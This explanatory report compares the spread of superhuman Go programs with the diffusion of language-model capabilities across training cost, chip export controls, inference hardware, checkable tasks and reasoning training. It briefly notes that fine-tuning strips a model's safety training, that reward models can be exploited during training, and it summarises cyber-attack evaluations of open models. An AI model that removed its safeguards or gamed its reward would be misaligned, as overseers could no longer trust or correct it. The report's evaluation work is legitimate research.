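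The general methods might help with other games and other uses of reinforcement learning, but Wu did not test them on language. Even the Go-specific predictions rest on the broader idea that a network learns faster if it gets feedback on the parts of a result as well as the whole.

A superhuman Go program cost $37,000, which a small company or a university department could afford. By 2026, Jang's final training run cost about $3,000, although he had KataGo to train against. Cheap training helps explain why so many people could eventually build strong Go programs, but not why the first followers succeeded so quickly.

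### GPT-3 and OPT-175B

Compute alone does not determine how long a system takes to copy. AlphaGo Zero and GPT-3 required similar amounts of compute to train, but Facebook released ELF OpenGo six and a half months after the AlphaGo Zero paper and, as Meta, released OPT-175B 23 months after GPT-3.

Rethink Priorities estimated what both language models cost, with 90% confidence intervals:

| | GPT-3 (May 2020) | OPT-175B (May 2022) |
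|---|---|---|
| Final training run | $12 million ($5–33 million) | $1.7 million ($1.5–2.3 million) |
| All computing, including experiments and failed runs | $49 million ($15–130 million) | $6 million ($4–10 million) |
| Core team | 25 people | 11 people |

Much of the sevenfold fall in the cost of the final run came from better chips. Meta used Nvidia's A100, which can be up to six times as efficient as the V100 that OpenAI had used. Published research and free software for large-scale training also made the job easier. Training a smaller model on more text, as DeepMind recommended in its 2022 work on the Chinchilla model, could have cut the cost by a further factor of three.

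The study ranked expertise as the next biggest obstacle after computing. A typical project to build a model like GPT-3 spent about 16 times as much on computing as on salaries, with a plausible range of 3 to 81 times. The raw training text cost well under $1 million, and most of the methods were public.

A larger computing budget could partly make up for a lack of skill. A developer with about $10 million to spend on computing could afford failed runs and needed only about four people, with two years' experience of training large models between them. With $2 million, only the top three to seven labs had the staff and hardware to succeed. EleutherAI, a collective of independent researchers, tried to reproduce GPT-3 but had not succeeded by the time of the study.

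The cost of computing explains EleutherAI's difficulty better than it explains Meta's delay. Meta had already used 2,000 GPUs for its Go program in 2018. Its work on OPT-175B took about 78 days, including 33 days of training, and the paper came out about four months after training ended. Most of Meta's 23-month delay had therefore passed before the project began. Rethink Priorities found that DeepMind and Google also had the computing power and engineers they needed, but were slow to recognise how useful models like GPT-3 were and how predictably they improved with size.

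Facebook had less to learn about Go. Its researchers had already built a Go program, Darkforest, and in 2016 had released the software framework behind ELF OpenGo. AlphaGo had also beaten Lee Sedol and Ke Jie before the AlphaGo Zero paper came out, so the approach was known to work. GPT-3 was the first model of its kind, so OPT-175B's lag of 23 months is counted from the first success. Counted the same way, from the Lee Sedol match, ELF OpenGo's lag was almost 26 months.

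The two copies also met different standards. OPT-175B passed Rethink Priorities' strict test of replication, but nobody showed that ELF OpenGo equalled the 40-day AlphaGo Zero, the version whose compute was close to GPT-3's. Facebook could finish ELF OpenGo sooner partly because it had less to match.

Part of the difference also depends on whether the lab that built the copy published it. DeepMind took seven months to build Gopher, almost exactly as long as Facebook took with ELF OpenGo, but did not release the weights. A rich lab that wanted to build its own system faced about the same lag in both cases. Everyone else waited longer for the language model because they needed a company willing to publish one.

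### DeepSeek-V3 and the largest runs

By 2024, training on the scale of GPT-3 was no longer unusual. Rahman and colleagues had found 81 models trained with more than 10²³ operations by April of that year, and anyone could download the weights of 38 of them. At December 2023 prices, a training run of 10²³ operations cost hundreds of thousands of dollars. But frontier models were by then using far more computation. GPT-4 had used about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, more than 60 times as many as GPT-3.

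DeepSeek's technical report on V3, published in December 2024, shows how cheaply a follower could train a strong model. Training took 2.788 million hours on Nvidia H800 chips. At an assumed rental price of $2 an hour, that comes to $5.576 million. V3 has 37 billion parameters active for each token and learned from 14.8 trillion tokens, so by the usual rule of six operations per parameter per token, it used

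6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴

This is about ten times GPT-3's compute for less than half the estimated cost of GPT-3's final run, so each operation had become more than 20 times cheaper.

The $5.6 million is only part of the cost of developing V3, though it is often mistaken for the total. DeepSeek said the figure excludes earlier research and experiments with the model's design, methods and data. It also excludes salaries and the reinforcement learning that later turned V3 into the reasoning model R1. Rethink Priorities estimates that all the computing for GPT-3 and OPT-175B cost about four times as much as the final runs. The same ratio would put V3 at more than $20 million. The $5.6 million is also based on rental prices. Buying the 2,048 H800s DeepSeek used would cost over $60 million at $30,000 each.

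V3 used about a sixth of GPT-4's compute, which is not surprising for a model released 21 months later. Kembery cites an estimate that better algorithms halve the compute needed for a given performance every 8.4 months, which would mean an almost sixfold drop over 21 months. V3 was also a better model than GPT-4, so DeepSeek was probably somewhat ahead of the trend.

The compute needed to train a superhuman Go program fell much faster than the compute needed to match a given language model. At the language-model rate, a fiftyfold reduction like KataGo's would take about four years. Wu, working largely on his own, achieved it within about a year of Facebook's paper on ELF OpenGo.

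Leading companies rarely publish their training compute now, so figures for the largest runs are mostly projections. Rahman and colleagues expected frontier training compute to keep growing fourfold a year, which would put the largest models above 10²⁷ operations by 2026. At V3's price per operation, a run of that size would cost about $1.7 billion, nearly 900 times as much as ELF OpenGo's. Kembery cites a trend in which the cost of a given level of performance falls a thousandfold in five years. If that trend holds, a follower would have to wait almost five years to train an equally good model for what Facebook spent on ELF OpenGo.

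Few of the leaders' competitors wait that long. Open-weight models were two to ten months behind the leading models in 2026, depending on the test. Better algorithms alone reduce the compute a follower needs by only about 40% in six months. A developer that is six months behind must therefore still use a lot of compute, or find savings beyond the general trend.

### Chips that followers cannot buy

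Chinese developers now face an obstacle to getting chips that AlphaGo's followers did not. DeepMind trained on Google's own chips, but Facebook could use Nvidia GPUs instead, and Tencent could buy the same GPUs.

In October 2022, the United States barred exports to China of Nvidia's A100 and H100, then the leading chips for training AI. Nvidia responded with the H800, which kept most of the H100's computing speed but had slower connections between chips. A year later, a second set of rules barred exports of the H800 too. DeepSeek trained V3 on H800s and wrote much of its software to work around the slow connections.

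DeepSeek trained a model close to the frontier despite the controls, but they affected how it worked and what it could try next. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, told a Chinese interviewer in July 2024 that the company's problem was the embargo on advanced chips, not money. The controls' effect grows over time, because old chips fall further behind as Nvidia releases faster ones.

It is hard to measure how much the controls have slowed Chinese companies, because nobody can observe how far behind Chinese models would be without the controls. Some companies also found ways around the restrictions, and the rules kept changing. In December 2025, President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200, a stronger chip than the H800, to approved Chinese customers.

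If the controls leave a Chinese lab with a third of the leader's compute, as Aschenbrenner's guess implies, the lab would need about 13 months of ordinary algorithmic progress to catch up. The best Chinese models trail by less than that on every test in the comparison of public and private benchmarks. Either their developers have more compute than the guess implies, or they are saving compute in ways that weren't available to the leaders, who trained their models first.

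## Model size and the cost of running a copy

When developers publish a model's weights, others don't have to pay to train it, but they still need a computer that can run it. A gaming computer can run a superhuman Go program. The strongest open-weight language models of 2026 need equipment that rents for more than $50 an hour, so many more people can download a copy than can run one at home.

### Superhuman Go on a home graphics card

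The 40-block AlphaGo Zero network has about 47 million weights, or 190 megabytes at four bytes each. KataGo's largest networks are bigger but still under a gigabyte.

In 2017, Pascutto measured 9.3 seconds a move on his gaming card. That was too slow to train a network like AlphaGo Zero's at home, but fast enough for one person to play a game. Later programs need much less search. The KataGo network from December 2023 is superhuman with 64 simulations a move, which Pascutto's card could run on AlphaGo Zero's network in about 0.4 seconds.

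ELF OpenGo had also needed only one GPU to beat professionals, so once Facebook released the weights, anyone with a suitable GPU could run a superhuman player. A larger computer could search further and play better.

### Fitting a language model into memory

The memory that a model's weights need depends on how many there are and how precisely the computer stores them:

memory in bytes = number of parameters × bits per parameter / 8

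Moonshot's Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, 16 times as many as GPT-3. Storing K3's parameters would take 5.6 terabytes at 16 bits each, or 1.4 terabytes at 4 bits each.

Quantization means storing weights with fewer bits. A 16-bit number can take 65,536 values and a 4-bit number only 16, so quantization rounds the weights, which usually makes the model slightly worse. Moonshot reduced this loss by using 4-bit weights during the later stages of K3's training, which let the model adjust to the rounding. The published files take up 1.56 terabytes, according to Runpod, a company that rents out GPUs. They are larger than they would be at 4 bits throughout because some parts of the model still use 16 bits. Outside developers have compressed many of the weights further, to about one bit, but that version still takes up 594 gigabytes.

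K3 is a 1.56-terabyte download that fits on a two-terabyte drive, so almost anyone can store a copy. Running it at a normal speed requires loading the weights into GPU memory. Nvidia's RTX 5090, a top gaming card, has 32 gigabytes of memory, so it would take 49 cards to hold the weights alone.

### Why sparse models still need so much memory

K3 is a mixture-of-experts, or sparse, model. Nearly every layer contains 896 small networks, called experts, and uses 16 of them for each token. Moonshot's model card lists 104 billion active parameters per token, less than 4% of the total.

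K3 therefore needs surprisingly little arithmetic to run. A language model performs about two operations per active parameter for each token, or roughly 208 billion operations per token for K3. AlphaGo Zero needed about 54 trillion operations to choose a move using 1,600 simulations. K3 can write about 260 tokens, or a long paragraph, with the same number of operations.

Sparsity doesn't reduce the memory needed, because the next token may use different experts. The GPU maker AMD (2026) calculates that K3's selectable experts take up 1,446 of its 1,561 gigabytes. A home user could leave them on a drive and load 16 per layer as needed, but would have to read about 26 gigabytes for every token. A fast home drive reads around 10 gigabytes a second, so K3 would generate one token every two or three seconds.

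### What the hardware costs

Eight Nvidia B300 chips, with 288 gigabytes of memory each, can hold K3 and leave roughly 700 gigabytes for its working memory. Eight of the slightly older B200s fall about 25 gigabytes short. *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026), from the team behind vLLM, free software for running language models, therefore recommends at least 16 B200s.

Runpod charges $71.92 an hour for eight B300s. Running them all year would cost about $630,000, and three weeks would cost as much as David Wu's whole training run for KataGo. Thunder Compute, another rental company, found that providers' list prices in October 2026 ranged from $7.10 to $17.80 per chip-hour, which is $57 to $142 an hour for eight. Eight chips are a minimum, and according to Runpod, Moonshot recommends 64 or more for serving many customers.

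Some capable models are much smaller, such as Z.ai's GLM-5.3, which has 753 billion parameters. NVIDIA's *When One GPU Isn't Enough* (2026) explains how to run it on two linked workstations. The workstations together produced up to 608 tokens a second across 16 simultaneous requests, enough for a small team.

| Model | Parameters | Memory for the weights | Hardware that can hold it |
|---|---|---|---|
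| AlphaGo Zero (40 blocks) | 47 million | 0.19 GB at 32 bits | One gaming card |
| OPT-175B | 175 billion | 350 GB at 16 bits | Five 80 GB A100s |
| GLM-5.3 | 753 billion | 464 GB, mostly at 4 bits | Two workstations with one GB300 chip each |
| Kimi K3 | 2.8 trillion | 1,561 GB, mostly at 4 bits | Eight B300s |

The stronger K3.1 Pro is a further-trained version of K3 with the same number of parameters, according to Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog*.

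### Long reasoning multiplies the cost

A reasoning token costs as much to generate as an answer token, so a model that writes 10,000 tokens of reasoning for a 500-token answer costs 21 times as much to run as it would without the reasoning. K3 always reasons, but users can choose between three levels of effort. Moonshot used the highest level for all the scores it published, so someone who has the weights but can't afford that much reasoning may get worse performance than the benchmarks suggest.

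The extra tokens take longer to generate on slow hardware. With 16 of Nvidia's GB300 chips, vLLM ran K3 at 118 tokens a second for a single user, or 370 with a small helper model that predicts several tokens ahead for K3 to check. At 118 tokens a second, 10,500 tokens take about a minute and a half. They would take more than seven hours on the home computer that loads the model's experts from a drive.

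Long texts also use memory. AMD estimates that a single session of a million tokens, the longest K3 can handle, needs about 15 extra gigabytes on each of eight GPUs. Runpod limited its eight-GPU setup to 128,000 tokens per session so that it could run 16 sessions at once.

Go programs also play better with more computation per move, but a home computer can easily do enough search for superhuman play.

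### How long until one gaming card is enough?

People with only a gaming card can wait for smaller models to improve. In August 2025, Epoch AI estimated that one RTX 5090, which then cost under $2,500, could run open models that matched the frontier of 6 to 12 months earlier. One example is EXAONE 4.0, from the South Korean company LG, whose 32 billion parameters take up about 16 gigabytes at 4 bits each. In July 2025 it scored 74% on a set of graduate-level science questions. OpenAI's o1 had scored 75% seven months earlier, and the best closed model available in July 2025 scored 87%.

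Open models of any size were about 3.5 months behind the frontier on average in 2025, so being limited to models that run on a gaming card added between two and nine months. That range is rough because Epoch AI measured the two lags differently. Epoch AI also warned that developers are more likely to tune small models for particular benchmarks, so these models' lag in everyday use may be longer.

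*Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* repeated Epoch AI's conclusion that the wait is a year or less. If that still held in December 2026, a gaming card could run a model about as good as GPT-5.2, which OpenAI released a year earlier. But the underlying estimate is 16 months old, and the best open models have grown quickly since. Kimi K2.6, the best open model in April 2026, had a trillion parameters, and K3 had almost three times as many in July.

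Falling prices are consistent with Epoch AI's estimate. *The Price of Progress* (Thompson, 2025) found that the price of reaching a given benchmark score fell five- to tenfold a year. At that rate, work that costs $72 today would cost $7 to $14 in a year. The paper also found that much of the progress on advanced benchmarks came from using more expensive models. Running costs, like training costs, therefore fall for older abilities but stay high for the newest ones.

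### Renting an open model by the token

Most people who want to use K3 don't need their own copy, because companies with the hardware run open models and charge by the token. Thunder Compute reports that Moonshot and OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many hosts, offer K3 at $3 per million tokens read and $15 per million written. The 10,500-token answer would cost about 16 cents.

Renting a private machine is rarely as cheap as buying tokens from a host. An hour on eight B300s costs $71.92, which would buy 4.8 million output tokens from a host. To match that, a customer would have to keep the machine writing more than 1,300 tokens a second for the whole hour. That is over three times vLLM's best speed for a single user, which took twice as many chips. Hosts can charge less because they process many customers' requests together, so the chips can use each weight they read from memory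 for several requests. Runpod, which sells both services, recommends paying by the token for most steady, moderate use.

Even the higher price may not prevent some dangerous uses. A commenter on the LessWrong post *Catch-up algorithmic progress might actually be 60× per year* agreed that the tasks today's models can do cost very little to run, so the running cost wouldn't really matter if one of those tasks were catastrophically risky. The browser attacks that Ament and colleagues built with GLM-5.3 cost roughly $1,000 each, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, and many criminals could afford that.

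### Who can build a large model, and who can run one privately

A model's size is a better guide to how many people can run it privately than to how many developers can build one. GPT-3 has about 3,700 times as many parameters as AlphaGo Zero's network, but the two needed similar amounts of training compute. AlphaGo Zero was therefore cheap to run even though it was expensive to build.

Large models make development harder, but a company that can afford to train a frontier model can afford to run it. A year on eight B300s costs about a ninth of DeepSeek's $5.6 million estimate for V3's final training run. Several companies built very large open models at almost the same time. Tunguz (2026), a venture capitalist, lists three that appeared within five days in July 2026: Thinking Machines released the 975-billion-parameter Inkling, Moonshot launched K3, and Alibaba previewed the 2.4-trillion-parameter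 Qwen 3.8.

For everyone else, a model's size often determines whether they run it on their own equipment or use someone else's. Customers who pay by the token send their prompts to a host, which can record them, refuse them or close the account. If one host turns a customer away, the customer may find another, because any company with the weights and enough chips can offer the same model. The developer of a closed model can cut off access everywhere.

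Hosted access also gives customers less control over the model. Training K3 further is one way to remove its safety training. Runpod doesn't allow this on its shared K3 service, but does on machines that customers rent whole. Someone who wants a modified K3 still needs a large machine, but can rent one for a few hours at a time.

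## Perfect simulators and clear win signals

Developers who don't download someone else's weights can train their own Go system from the rules alone. Sceptics think this is a large part of why superhuman Go spread so fast. If they are right, language model developers who trail the leaders should be closest to them on tasks where a program can check the result.

### Training and testing without the leader

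Wu started KataGo from random play and used no outside games. In 19 days the program played 4.2 million games against itself, which gave it 241 million training examples. He could also measure its progress without access to anyone else's program. A new version had to win at least 100 of 200 games against the current one before it took over self-play.

Two hundred games are too few to detect a small improvement. When two versions are close in strength, the typical error in a win rate measured over n games is about

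0.5 / √n

If the new version's true win rate is 51%, telling it apart from 50% with reasonable confidence requires a standard error of about half a percentage point, which takes 10,000 games. At its average rate, KataGo's main run played that many games in a little over an hour, for less than $100 at $3 per chip-hour. A company would need about 10,000 human judgments to measure with equal precision whether its chatbot had begun to give better advice.

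The win signal is clear, but it contains little information. Wu notes that each game provides "only one noisy binary result". The result is noisy because a program can play well for 200 moves and then lose through one blunder. KataGo recorded about 57 training examples per game, and all of them shared that game's result.

On the Dwarkesh Podcast, Jang imagined two equally strong programs playing 100 games of 300 moves each. One wins 51 games to 49 because it found a single better move. If its developer trains it to imitate the winner of every game, it will practise thousands of moves that made no difference for every one that did. Go programs overcome this problem by using search, which gives the network a target for each move, and by playing a very large number of games.

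### Language tasks that resemble Go

A language task resembles Go to the extent that a program can work out what each action leads to and judge the final result.

| Task | Can a program work out what follows from an action? | Can a program judge the result? |
|---|---|---|
| Go | Yes, from the rules | Yes |
| Writing a formal proof | Yes, a proof checker tracks what is left to prove | Yes |
| Solving a contest maths problem | Only for routine steps such as calculations | Yes, by comparing the final answer |
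| Writing software | Yes, by running the code | Partly, because tests can miss faults |
| A week of office work | Only in a simulated office | Rarely, so experts usually grade it |
| Choosing a research question | No | No, and the answer may take years |
| Persuading someone | No | Only by observing or asking people |

Formal proofs are the closest match to Go, because a computer can check them line by line. Math contest problems are a slightly weaker match, because a model can reach the right number by faulty reasoning.

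Even these tasks differ from Go in their source of practice material. By playing itself, a Go program always has an opponent of equal strength, so about half its games are wins, however badly it plays. A developer training a model on maths has to find problems that the model can already solve some of the time.

Dwarkesh Patel explained why this matters with a sentence that begins "The sky is". Suppose an untrained model gives the right next word, "blue", a probability p of one in 100,000. Showing it the right word provides −log₂ p bits of information, or about 17. If the model guesses a word and learns only whether the guess was right, it receives on average

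−p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

bits, or about 0.0002. At p = ½, both methods provide one bit. Trial and error is therefore extremely slow for a model that almost always fails, and self-play in Go avoids that problem from the first game.

### Why tree search is hard to apply to text

AlphaGo's search gives each possible move a bonus proportional to

P × √N / (1 + n)

where P is the network's probability for the move, N is the number of simulations that have passed through the current position, and n is the number that have tried this move. The formula works if the search returns to promising moves many times. With 1,600 simulations and roughly 250 legal moves, it can.

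In text, the designer first has to decide what counts as a move. If a move is a whole sentence or step of reasoning, the search will almost never repeat one, as Jang pointed out. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, even a five-token phrase has 10²⁵ possible versions, so the visit count n would almost always be 0 or 1. AlphaGo Zero learns from these counts, and here they would give it no basis for preferring one sentence over another.

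If a move is a single token, the search will repeat itself more often. But Jang suspects it would then favour obvious thoughts that are correct but don't solve the problem.

Search also requires evaluating unfinished work, as AlphaGo's value network does for Go positions. Judging whether a partial argument will lead to a correct conclusion is much harder. Without a good estimate, the model has to finish each attempt to evaluate it.

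Jang explains that current training usually treats a whole answer as one action, so a correct answer strengthens both its useful and its pointless steps. A finished attempt therefore has the same weakness as the games in his example.

Jang recalled that Google researchers had tried tree structures for reasoning in 2023 or 2024. Language models already do something like search when they write out an approach, detect that it fails and backtrack. They can learn from checkable results without AlphaGo's search, but need more attempts to learn the same amount.

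### Building simulators for office and software work

Developers can build a simulator where none exists. A training environment has a starting situation, tools the model can use and a program that scores what it does. Some developers make their own environments, and others buy them or use shared collections. Cloutier and colleagues ran many of their tests with environments from a hub run by Prime Intellect, the company that gave Jang his computing power.

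Evaluators build their tests in much the same way. To test whether attackers can hijack AI agents, CAISI created a simulated workplace with artificial emails, calendar entries and documents. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) uses a simulated company network called The Last Ones. It has about 20 machines, and a complete attack involves 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours.

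Such simulators are much less convenient than the rules of Go. Experts had to design the network, which has no active defenders and no penalty for setting off an alarm. A model trained only on this network could learn habits that would fail against a real company.

Each attempt also costs much more than a game of Go. AISI estimates that, at advertised prices, a full-length run on the network costs $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. Ten thousand such runs would cost between about $12,000 and $460,000, while 10,000 of KataGo's games cost less than $100. A developer running its own model would pay less than the advertised price, but the difference would still be large.

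A follower can nevertheless make quick progress this way. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 in June 2026 and announced GLM-5.3 59 days later. noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026) quotes the company's announcement: "Scaling post-training is all we did for GLM-5.3". Post-training is everything that follows pretraining, including reinforcement learning. Z.ai therefore produced what Epoch AI ranked as the best open-weight model for cybersecurity without pretraining a new model. Z.ai did not say in the announcement how much of the gain came from training environments.

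### Are followers closest on checkable tasks?

Some results fit the sceptics' prediction. In CAISI's tests, GLM-5.2 solved 98.6% of one set of contest maths problems and GPT-5.5 solved all of them. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) lists scores of 88.3 for Kimi K3 and 88.8 for GPT-5.6 Sol on Terminal-Bench, which tests work done through typed computer commands. On professional knowledge work, which experts grade, the same report puts K3 92 Elo points behind Claude Fable 5. On the usual Elo scale, that gap means graders would prefer Fable's work about 63% of the time.

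Other results contradict it. On PortBench, which uses hidden tests to check rewritten programs, GLM-5.2 scored 42% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%. A program can also easily check whether a model has found several facts planted in a very long text. On such a test, Mozilla reports 89% for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and 41% for DeepSeek V4 Pro. K3 beat the leading American models on front-end coding tests, but developers judged those by blind vote rather than with automatic checks.

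Evidence from 2025 also didn't support the prediction that capabilities spread faster in fields with clear win signals. NIST found that DeepSeek's V3.1 trailed the best American model most in software engineering and cybersecurity, where programs can check much of the work.

The maths scores are also weaker support than they look. Both models score so close to 100% that the test can't measure the gap between them. CAISI used a prompt that Z.ai supplied, and the scores were 5–10% lower without it. Contest problems also don't measure how far open models trail in proving new theorems, though formal proof is the mathematical task most like Go.

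### Practice for the test

A checkable task is easy to practise and easy to turn into a benchmark. Cloutier and colleagues point out that developers can raise their scores on a public benchmark by creating many training environments that closely imitate it. A short lag on such a benchmark could therefore mean that the ability was easy to copy or that the developer had practised for the test.

Private tests reduce this problem, but few allow a fair comparison between types of task. In the comparison of 17 benchmarks, open models were furthest behind in reasoning. However, all three reasoning benchmarks were private, so the lag may have been longer because the questions were secret.

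Epoch AI also tried six models on 11 tasks from its own work, such as designing graphics and drafting short research articles. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that the leading closed models did best on well-defined tasks like coding and data analysis, while open-weight models "struggled even on well-defined tasks". Eleven tasks with one attempt each are a small sample, but developers had little chance to prepare their models for them, and clear goals were not enough for the open models to match the closed ones.

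### Short tasks and long ones

Cybersecurity should be a good test of the prediction, because a program can often confirm that an attack worked. Yet Epoch AI's lag for cybersecurity is longer than its overall lag:

| Type of task | Source | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| All types | Epoch AI, January–May 2026 | 4 months on average |
| All types | CAISI, GLM-5.2 | 6 months |
| Cybersecurity | Epoch AI, October 2026 | 6–7 months |
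| Cybersecurity | CAISI, GLM-5.2 | 4 months |
| Short cybersecurity tasks | AISI, GLM-5.2 | 4 months |
| Long attacks on simulated networks | AISI, GLM-5.2 | Almost 7 months |
| Tasks of increasing length | Mozilla, using METR's data | 4.4 months |
| Visual reasoning about furniture assembly | Epoch AI, September 2026 | About 7 months |

Epoch AI's main figures for the cybersecurity lag and the overall lag are closer than they seem. The cybersecurity figure dates from 16 October, two months after Z.ai announced GLM-5.3, so the lag at the announcement was only four to five months. The overall figure is an average over an earlier period. On Raschka's index of general ability, Kimi K3 was almost six months behind by 16 October. The cybersecurity lag may therefore have been barely longer than the overall lag at the time.

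CAISI's assessment of GLM-5.2 avoids this mismatch by measuring one model on one date, and it found a shorter lag in cybersecurity than overall. That supports the prediction, but AISI's results for the same model suggest that "cybersecurity" is too broad a category. GLM-5.2 matched closed models from four months earlier on short tests of particular skills, but on long attacks it only matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. In The Last Ones, it stalled at step 11.

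Kimi K3 had the same difficulty with long attacks. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that K3 reached step 17 on average, while the strongest American models reached step 28.5. K3 completed the whole attack once in ten attempts, and the two most reliable closed models completed it six and seven times.

The institutes also asked K3 to turn 41 known flaws in the software that runs web pages in Google's Chrome browser into working attacks, giving credit for partial progress. K3 scored 32%, while The Decoder gives the leading American models' average as 76.2%. K3 never reached the most serious stage, in which an attacker can run any code on the target. The strongest models reached it for about 20 of the flaws.

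Skill at long tasks would be harder to copy if the cost of each training signal matters as much as its clarity. A follower can easily tell whether a model has taken over a simulated network, but each attempt is long and expensive, and a weak model will usually fail. A richer leader can afford more attempts. On this explanation, Go was easy to practise, as the sceptics say, but because each game was short and cheap to run as well as having a clear win signal.

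The evidence for this explanation is still thin. AISI has fewer simulated networks than short tasks, and it could not tell whether models stalled because they lacked a particular hacking skill or because they could not keep to a long plan. Mozilla's estimate of 4.4 months, based on data from the research group METR on the length of tasks models can complete, is close to Epoch AI's overall average and shows no extra lag.

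The Decoder suggests that distillation may explain K3's poor results on the browser attacks. If American companies block many cybersecurity requests in their public models, for example, a follower's model trained on those models' answers would get many examples of ordinary coding but few of a complete attack.

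## From o1 to DeepSeek-R1: how reasoning training spread

Contest maths is one of the language tasks most like Go. In September 2024 OpenAI showed that reinforcement learning could make a language model far better at it. Within months several competitors had done the same without knowing OpenAI's method. This episode is the most direct test of the comparison with Go in the language-model record.

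### What OpenAI disclosed

OpenAI released o1-preview on 12 September 2024 and published results for o1, a stronger version that customers could not yet use. One of the tests was the 2024 AIME, a maths exam for strong American school students. GPT-4o, an earlier OpenAI model, solved 9.3% of the problems on a single attempt, compared with 44.6% for o1-preview and 74.4% for o1.

OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) gave competitors the general idea, which was to use large-scale reinforcement learning to train a model to write a long chain of thought before it answered. Accuracy kept rising with more of this training and with more time to think about each question. The announcement included several of o1-preview's chains of thought, so outsiders could see what successful reasoning looked like.

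OpenAI did not explain how it rewarded o1 during training, which problems it used or how much computing the training took. Users could see only a summary of the model's reasoning. OpenAI gave "competitive advantage" as one reason for hiding the full version. It also wanted the option of monitoring the raw reasoning, which it thought would reveal less if the model had been trained to make it presentable.

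### What outsiders expected

A common guess was that o1 used tree search, as AlphaGo had. Another was that OpenAI had trained a second model to score each step of the reasoning.

Soon after o1's launch, Vladimir Nesov made the comparison with Go explicit in a LessWrong post, *OpenAI o1, Llama 4, and AlphaZero of LLMs*. AlphaZero had gained its ability without outside data, using only compute, and o1 had shown that a model of GPT-4's class could learn to reason at length. Nesov thought that if someone could combine the two, open-weight models might not be as helpless as they seemed.

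He suspected that o1 itself had needed a lot of human labelling, which would make it very complicated to reproduce. But once ordinary chatbots were good enough to do the labelling, other developers could cheaply add reasoning training to weights that were already public. That worried him because a company tests a model before publishing its weights, and those tests would not show what the model could do after someone else had trained it to reason.

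Competitors needed much less labelling than Nesov feared, and they caught up quickly:

| Date | Days after o1-preview | Model or paper | AIME 2024, single attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 September 2024 | 0 | o1-preview (OpenAI) | 44.6% |
| 27 November 2024 | 76 | QwQ-32B-Preview (Alibaba), open weights | 50.0% |
| 20 January 2025 | 130 | DeepSeek-R1, open weights and a published method | 79.8% |
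| 20 January 2025 | 130 | Kimi k1.5 (Moonshot), published method | 77.5% |
| 5 March 2025 | 174 | QwQ-32B (Alibaba), open weights | "Comparable" to R1, according to Alibaba |
| 17 March 2025 | 186 | *DAPO* (ByteDance and Tsinghua University), code and data | 50% |

### When did the followers catch up?

On AIME alone, the lag was 76 days. Alibaba's first reasoning model, QwQ-32B-Preview, slightly outscored o1-preview on the exam, and Willison (2024), in *QwQ*, described the model as clearly inspired by o1. It was much weaker elsewhere, scoring 54.5% on a set of graduate-level science questions where o1-preview scored 73.3%. The Decoder also reported that it switched languages, got stuck in loops and struggled with common sense.

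R1 matched o1 more convincingly. DeepSeek compared it with the December 2024 version of o1. The two were nearly level on AIME (79.8% for R1 and 79.2% for o1) and on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems (49.2% and 48.9%). R1 scored lower on the science questions (71.5% and 75.7%) and much lower on a test of obscure facts (30.1% and 47.0%). DeepSeek took o1's scores from OpenAI's reports because it had trouble accessing the model from mainland China.

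R1 solved 75% of the problems on the 2025 AIME, and o1 solved 80%. Those problems came out after R1's training, so memorised answers can't explain R1's maths results.

On Raschka's broad index, R1's lag is the full 130 days since o1-preview, but on Cloutier and colleagues' tests no open model matched o1-preview for eight and a half months. The 130-day figure fits contest maths and programming well but is probably too low for a model's abilities as a whole.

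### Training on right answers alone

DeepSeek published its method in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) and added much more detail when *Nature* published a peer-reviewed version that September. The company first trained an experimental model, R1-Zero, by applying only reinforcement learning to V3-Base, the pretrained model behind DeepSeek-V3.

For each question, the model wrote 16 answers. A program checked final answers to maths problems against known solutions and ran code against a set of tests. The model also earned a reward for putting its working and answer in the right places. DeepSeek did not show the model examples of good reasoning or grade its working. It also avoided using a neural network as a judge for these tasks, because a model in training can learn to exploit a judge's mistakes.

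The learning method is group relative policy optimization, or GRPO. It judges each answer against the others that the model gave to the same question. If answer i earns the reward rᵢ, its advantage is

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

If a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, and 4 of the 16 answers are right, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Each right answer then has an advantage of 0.75 / 0.43, or about 1.73, and each wrong one −0.25 / 0.43, or about −0.58. Training makes the 4 right answers more likely and the 12 wrong ones less likely.

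| Right answers out of 16 | Advantage of each right answer | Advantage of each wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | +3.87 | −0.26 |
| 4 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 15 | +0.26 | −3.87 |
| 16 | 0 | – |

A rare correct answer has a large effect on training. If the model's answers to a question are all wrong or all right, it learns nothing from that question.

Training adjusts the model to increase the average, over the group, of

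min(ρᵢAᵢ, clip(ρᵢ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)Aᵢ) − βD

Here ρᵢ is the probability that the adjusted model gives answer i, divided by the probability before the adjustment. The clip function limits ρᵢ to the range from 1 − ε to 1 + ε, so moving it outside that range in one update brings no further gain. D measures how far the model has drifted from an earlier copy of itself, and β sets the size of the penalty for drifting.

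PPO, the usual method before GRPO, needs a second network, about as large as the model, to predict the final reward from an unfinished answer, much as AlphaGo's value network predicts the result of an unfinished game. GRPO replaces this prediction with the group's average reward, which saves memory and computing. DeepSeek introduced GRPO in *DeepSeekMath* (2024), seven months before o1-preview, and used it to raise a small model's score on a set of contest problems from 46.8% to 51.7%. The company therefore already had an important part of the training method when OpenAI showed how much reinforcement learning could achieve.

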